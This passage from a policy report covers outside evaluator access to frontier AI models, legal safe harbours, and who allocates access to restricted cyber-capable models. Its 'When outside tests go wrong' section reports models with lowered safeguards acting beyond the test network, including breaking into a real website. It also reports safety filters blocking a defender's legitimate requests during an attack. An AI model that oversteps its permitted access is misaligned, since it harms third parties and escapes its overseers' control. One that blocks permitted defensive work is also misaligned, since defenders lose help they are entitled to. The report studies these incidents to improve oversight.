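- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards
- the reasoning of both versions, where it is available.

The company can provide this access through an API. It chooses the evaluators but must publish the criteria it uses to assess applications. An evaluator it accepts gets both free use of the model and permission to test it, much as Project Glasswing's partners did. Other researchers get nothing from the measure, and the Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. The duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already meets the Code's requirements.

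Appendix 3.5 separately requires companies to have independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for models that are similarly safe to one already shown to comply and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code requires adequate resources for these tests but does not explicitly promise free access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies must supply information such as past test results where the risk and the method warrant it.

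The Code does not mention AL1, AL2 or AL3. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1, partly because the post-release measure already obliges companies to provide model versions with few safeguards. They accept that others could interpret the Code differently, since much of the interpretation depends on words such as "appropriate".

Anthropic has signed the Code, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. That is a quarter of the Code's usual minimum. The AI Act's rules for such models already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access to a model or a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies can comply with the Act without following the Code. Meta declined to sign the Code when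 it came out but later took part in METR's pilot voluntarily.

### When outside tests go wrong

Lowering safeguards for a test is itself risky. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of cyber evaluations run by two outside testers.

AISI gave the models internet access and switched off their cyber filters to measure what they could do. It later identified 19 events in which models had acted outside the test network. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI considers it a possible cause that it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

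At Irregular, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake connected them. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

Anthropic found four similar incidents at a single evaluation partner, also caused by an accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search missed one of them. The company found the missing records while gathering material to share with METR, so outside scrutiny helped uncover the incident.

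Evaluators can also be targets of cyberattacks. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

These cases support strict conditions for tests with lowered safeguards. If a government institute and a specialist company can lose control of a test, a graduate student with the same model and a home-made test network probably could too. The testers were already among the most carefully chosen in the world, so stricter selection would not have prevented the accidents, but better isolation and monitoring might have. A developer could provide a secure test environment for many researchers to share, which would address the main danger without limiting access to a handful of organisations.

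### Legal protection for good-faith testing

An outsider who tests a model without a contract needs some assurance that the developer will not sue them or close their account. The EU Code provides this only for evaluators whom the company has selected for access under Measure 3.5. Companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

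The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges under the country's main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers work to find and correct security flaws, so it may not protect someone testing whether a model would help make a biological weapon. It also does not stop a company from closing a tester's account or suing over a breach of its terms.

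Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers promise researchers two safe harbours, one against legal action and one against account suspension. The second would probably make more difference to everyday research, because suspensions are routine, while a company would have to decide to sue, and suing a well-meaning researcher would look bad. Anthropic's exemption for approved research comes close to protection from suspension, while OpenAI offers only an appeal after a suspension.

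### Open-weight models as an alternative

Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model and inspect its activations without asking its developer, which amounts to AL3 on model access. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods reveal dangers that questioning a model misses, and much of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. Professional evaluators use these models too. METR has tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

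A developer can publish a model's parameters without publishing its training data or internal test results, so researchers may still have less information than AL1 requires. They also have to pay for computers powerful enough to run the model, which usage credits do not cover.

Findings about an open-weight model do not fully apply to a closed model with different training and safeguards. They are most useful as evidence about testing methods, such as whether fine-tuning brings out a skill that a model does not otherwise show, and about what attackers can already do with a model that nobody can withdraw.

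The delay is a bigger problem for anyone trying to give an early warning. The leading open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so researchers who rely on open-weight models usually can't study a new level of capability until attackers can also download a model that has it.

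## Concentration of access, and who else could allocate it

Researchers who can't wait for open-weight models to catch up need a developer's approval, and so do security teams that want a restricted model. Critics of this arrangement tend to make four complaints at once: few organisations have the most capable models, a handful of developers choose those organisations, being chosen brings a commercial advantage, and the choices leave out whole countries. Some of these complaints have much better evidence than others, and some have weakened since April 2026.

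### How many organisations have access

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak.

OpenAI's figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because one organisation may have several workspaces, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 2,000 had Daybreak Red instead of the much more restricted Daybreak Blue. By contrast, every Glasswing partner that met Anthropic's security requirements could run Mythos Preview.

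Both numbers are small compared with the number of defenders. Anthropic forecasts that "hundreds of thousands" of defenders will need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them by June and Daybreak 1% by September. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* provides a firmer comparison. It reports that nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure have enrolled in free vulnerability scanning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), almost four times Daybreak's total.

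Powerful models in general were less scarce than these figures suggest. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, so anyone could pay for a Mythos-class model, but most defenders lacked permission to use its security skills. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that its safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

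Anthropic's three tiers have been open to applicants since October, so the complaint that few organisations have access is weaker now than in the spring, when it was accurate. But the organisations that Anthropic picked first still have an advantage, because it moved Glasswing's existing members into Specialized Access, the highest tier.

### Who makes the choice

Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who gets access, even as they admit more organisations. Anthropic approved each of Glasswing's 200 members and OpenAI approved each of Daybreak's 2,000, and both developers can tighten their criteria or withdraw access. Axios reports that organisations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic to let them in. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026),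 so those it turned away could not tell who had been admitted.

Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, argued that private companies should not settle such questions alone. In Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Garg called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access, and compared it to how the industry learned to coordinate reports of software flaws in the 1990s.

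Developers reply that unrestricted access would help attackers. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to put models with Mythos-level cyber skills on general sale. That is a good reason for somebody to select users, but it doesn't explain why the developer should do the selecting, or why it should do so in private.

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about how strict the selection should be. In April it argued against restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI also promised to extend its programme to governments "at every level", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported. But OpenAI widened access by approving more applicants itself, so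 it still decided who got access.

Competition between the two developers gives applicants a second place to apply. A month after Glasswing began, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A person familiar with the model said it was roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

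How much a second developer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of honest applicants are rejected by both (0.1 × 0.1). If they reject the same people, the figure stays at 10%. One researcher reported passing Anthropic's check instantly and failing OpenAI's, which suggests that the mistakes differ. But the rules are nearly identical for independent researchers who want to build exploits, because Anthropic reserves that work for organisations and OpenAI makes few exceptions. The US government can also pressure both developers at once, as it did in June.

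Private selection also makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support restricted access as a way to gain time, but they accept that it reduces transparency and separates "AI haves and have-nots". When Anthropic called Mythos Preview a breakthrough, most of the people who could have tested that claim were partners it had chosen.

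### Whether access brings a commercial advantage

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to AI models, which makes the models' developers "kingmakers". CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security firms, were among Glasswing's launch partners, while many of their competitors had to wait for access.

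Other software companies could gain too. Waters suggested in an April Financial Times column, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, that a company unable to tell customers its products were "Mythos-vetted" would lose out to rivals that could.

Mosk's finding that access led firms to publish more flaws supports the first step of this argument, but it doesn't show that customers rewarded those firms. Buyers may even see a long list of newly published flaws as a bad sign. Neither Axios nor Waters gives figures for contracts won or lost, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured. It was probably largest in the first few weeks, before OpenAI offered a similar model. Bug bounty hunters displaced by this access may have lost more than rival companies did.

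Selective access also benefits developers. Axios describes it as "the best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are preparing to sell shares and can earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers.

Bruce Schneier, a US security expert, gave Waters a less flattering explanation for the restriction. He said Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding tool and could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. Waters concluded that outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from caution and how much from self-interest.

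Anthropic's prospectus later confirmed the shortage of computing that Schneier described. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June and still blocked risky security requests. A company that only wanted to save capacity could have raised the price or limited everyone's use. Scarcity may well have influenced how many organisations Anthropic admitted in April, but concern about misuse better explains which requests it went on blocking.

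### Whether credits tie defenders to one supplier

In September, a Mint editorial warned that organisations which accept a developer's security package may find it expensive to switch later, and that AI safety could become a club that shuts out small businesses and public bodies with tight budgets. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* similarly notes that the $1 billion commitment lowers the cost of defence but also installs OpenAI's models in the systems behind water treatment and regional banking.

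Competition authorities have looked at a similar kind of grant, the credits that cloud companies give to start-ups. France's competition authority raised concerns about them in a 2023 opinion on the cloud market, because the largest providers can use them to draw start-ups into services that are costly to leave. French law has since limited how long cloud credits may last.

Credits for AI models probably tie users to a provider less tightly than cloud credits do. A company that leaves a cloud provider may have to move all its data and rebuild its software. A program that sends requests to one model can often send them to another after modest changes. Hugging Face's team switched to a different model during the investigation of the attack on the company.

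However, verified access adds its own obstacles to changing developer. A utility that switches has to pass a new set of checks, and its staff have to learn which requests the new model will refuse. If the utility relies on a partner's product, it may not be able to choose the model.

The bill after the credits run out could also be large. A utility that uses the full $50,000 from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services over four months would pay $150,000 a year to continue at the same rate. It could cut back, wait for prices to fall or use a cheap open-weight model for ordinary scans. If it has built its security work around frequent use of OpenAI's models, it would have to change that work under any of these options.

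Large customers can protect themselves. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications and information agency, as saying that data on its use of OpenAI's models would help it "evaluate competing solutions" and control costs. A rural water district has no procurement team to do the same. A developer could reduce the problem by letting recipients spend part of a grant on other companies' models, but it would then be paying its competitors.

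The Mint editorial goes further and asks whether developers should be liable when their agents find flaws that someone exploits before defenders can fix them. Liability would give developers a reason to help small defenders quickly. It might also discourage developers from searching for flaws, unless the law protected searches done with the owner's consent.

### Which countries were left out

When Glasswing began, its named partners were mostly large American companies, including JPMorganChase. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts that spring that his bank also had permission to use Mythos Preview. European banks did not have that permission. On 29 April, Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said European banks needed the model to protect themselves and urged the EU to act, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank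 says* (2026).

The European Parliament arranged a session on Mythos for 6 May. Anthropic declined to attend because of the "short notice", which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

In the last week of May, the European Central Bank summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the risks. The central bank had no access to Mythos, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out, so it was questioning banks about a threat it could not examine. EU law requires banks to manage such risks but does not entitle them to access the tools. The access duty in the EU's Code of Practice would not have helped either, because it covers only selected evaluators.

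Free Press Journal names seven of the countries in the June expansion: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic kept the list of new members private, so the public could not tell whether it included any European banks. By November, OpenAI had given its cyber models to the EU's cyber agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. The EU agency used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have fixes.

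For these countries, exclusion was mostly a delay. In the race between discovery and repair described earlier, an organisation admitted two months late would have a head start of four months instead of six. If its repairs take four months, the attackers' chance of winning rises from 34% to 50%. This increase applies only to software the organisation has to check itself, since it still benefits from its suppliers' repairs.

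Most countries had no organisation in the group even after June, and Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies. OpenAI's commitment to small defenders also began in the US. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this is unfair and also bad for security, because global digital infrastructure depends on some organisations outside the US. They add that foreign defenders need engineers and suitable tools as much as credits.

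After the US order in June, countries that have access cannot be sure of keeping it. A government that builds its cyber defence on an American model therefore depends on American export policy as well as on the developer. This gives a European agency a practical reason to keep a capable open-weight model ready, even if it is several months behind.

### Who else could allocate access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options for who decides how freely people may use an AI system. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use coarse rules. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies systems against published tests.

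The table similarly compares the main alternative bodies that could allocate credits and permission. Most of them have never allocated access to a restricted model, so the entries on speed and capture are judgements.

| Allocator | Who decides | Who pays | Speed | Who could capture it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, as now | Each developer | The developer, then the user | Days to weeks | The developer's sales interests and largest customers | Rejected applicants have no outside appeal |
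| Public research pool | Public reviewers, within the suppliers' rules | Government and companies that donate | Probably weeks to months | Companies that supply the models | Permission for restricted models |
| Sector body | Staff who know the members | Members, government or a developer | Fast for existing members | Large members or the main supplier | Independent researchers and non-members |
| Independent body | Experts using published criteria | Undecided | Slow to set up | Developers that supply money and expertise | It has no models of its own |
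| Government direction | Officials | Taxpayers, or developers under an agreement | Fast in an emergency, often slow otherwise | Intelligence agencies and contractors | Foreign users and critics of the government |

### A public pool

The US already has a public pool for researchers, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists the pilot's offers, which include API credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and time on large clusters of AI chips.

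In September 2026, NSF, the US government's science funding agency, announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

A researcher can therefore get credits for Claude without applying to Anthropic's own $1,000 programme. But NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that individual resources can have their own eligibility rules, so Anthropic, which still supplies the model, may influence who can use it. NSF also expects the next phase to depend on continued partnerships with leading technology companies. A company that disliked how researchers used its credits could stop donating them.

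For research on dangerous capabilities, the chips may be more useful than the credits, because researchers can use them to run and modify open-weight models. NAIRR cannot give them the same access to closed models. The pilot's call for proposals was also limited to researchers and educators at US institutions, and GovTech reports that it is still difficult to make researchers aware of what is available.

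### Sector bodies

An organisation that already serves a sector could allocate access among its members. MS-ISAC, which supports thousands of US public bodies, would know which water systems are genuine, which are under attack and which have staff who could use a model. It could vet a utility once for several developers, so the utility would not have to apply to each one separately.

Funding is the weak point of having sector bodies allocate access. MS-ISAC lost its federal support in 2025, and a body that relied on OpenAI for its members' credits might hesitate to recommend a competitor. If members paid for the body instead, the largest banks or utilities could steer access towards themselves. Neither arrangement would do much for graduate students or freelance bug hunters, who belong to no sector.

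### An independent body

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and public organisations might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Anthropic did not say that this body would decide who gets access to restricted models.

In Toh and Jain's more detailed version, national AI safety institutes would apply the rules in their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, the evidence required and the conditions of access. Their model is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Applicants would then know the rules in advance, and anyone could check a developer's rejection against the published criteria.

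The comparison with internet standards is limited because anyone can implement a published protocol, but only the developer can run a closed model. The independent body would need either a contract or a law to make a developer honour its decisions. It would also have to hire people who understand the newest models, many of whom work for the developers. Models could go through several generations in the year or two governments spent setting it up.

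### Government direction

In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should take a leading role alongside the developers. They say developers cannot see the whole threat because they lack classified intelligence and don't know which systems federal agencies depend on most. Federal agencies also write software that no Glasswing partner is responsible for, so only the government can repair it.

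Under their proposal, a task force would identify the most important defenders, and officials would negotiate agreements guaranteeing those defenders access to current and future models, including cheap models as well as the most capable ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which is too expensive for routine defence of a large network.

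Ee and Kraprayoon liken their proposal to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The government would first choose which defenders to help, either because they serve many customers or because their failure would do the most harm. It would then pay for tools that suit those defenders and send engineers to install them. One existing programme is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon think security vendors have little incentive to serve small, varied organisations like these, so markets alone would be slow to help.

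*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that the government should coordinate repairs. The Treasury already leads the clearinghouse set up under the June executive order. CSIS also wants Congress to fund work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which could use this money, unlike credits, to pay staff.

Government control has its own dangers. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a zero-day flaw secret so they can use it for spying, and the NSA has a central role in deciding which models the government reviews. CSIS recommends that agencies keep none of the flaws found during those reviews secret, because Chinese models are close enough behind to find the same ones within months. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that agencies complied, since the testing is classified. Officials could also favour political allies or refuse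 researchers who criticise the government.

OpenAI wants governments to do more, but mostly in ways other than allocating access. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, the services that host models, and their customers to secure the systems they control. It also supports stronger public institutions to test models before release. These measures could make it safer to widen access, but they would not by themselves give rejected applicants anywhere to appeal.

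### Emergency access

Governments may be most useful when a victim cannot wait for a developer's review. In October, attackers targeted OpenCode, which makes a popular coding tool, for 48 hours. Frontier models helped OpenCode defend itself until their safety filters blocked further requests. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack, and OpenAI happened to approve the application during it.

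Two Yale law students, Dagher and Xiao, tell this story in Mint and propose a government-run emergency service. A victim could call and get monitored access to models without the usual filters for perhaps 72 hours. CISA already knows many of the organisations that might call, and it has issued more than 4,300 warnings of attacks in progress since late 2022. Dagher and Xiao add that lying to a federal agency is a crime, which should deter impostors.

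That threat would do little to deter a criminal group abroad, so the service would still need quick identity checks and close monitoring. Developers would have to agree to it in advance, and someone would have to pay for the computing. It would suit an organisation like Hugging Face during an attack, but it wouldn't help a researcher who needs months to study a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Access for public research

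Most of these proposals treat access as a way to repair software. CSIS also wants more people outside the companies to study the models. It recommends public money for academics, including money for computing, and charitable funding for technical work at nonprofits. It also proposes an organisation, possibly a new federally funded research centre, with access to the training data, algorithms and weights of the most advanced models.

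Such a centre would have deeper access than almost any outside evaluator has today, without depending on one developer's goodwill or money. But developers would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable secrets, and a copy of the weights in another building would give spies another target. The CSIS proposal would protect the companies' confidential information, so the public might have to rely on the centre's judgement much as it now relies on METR's. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the CSIS report, though the proposal would expose Google's models to more outside scrutiny.
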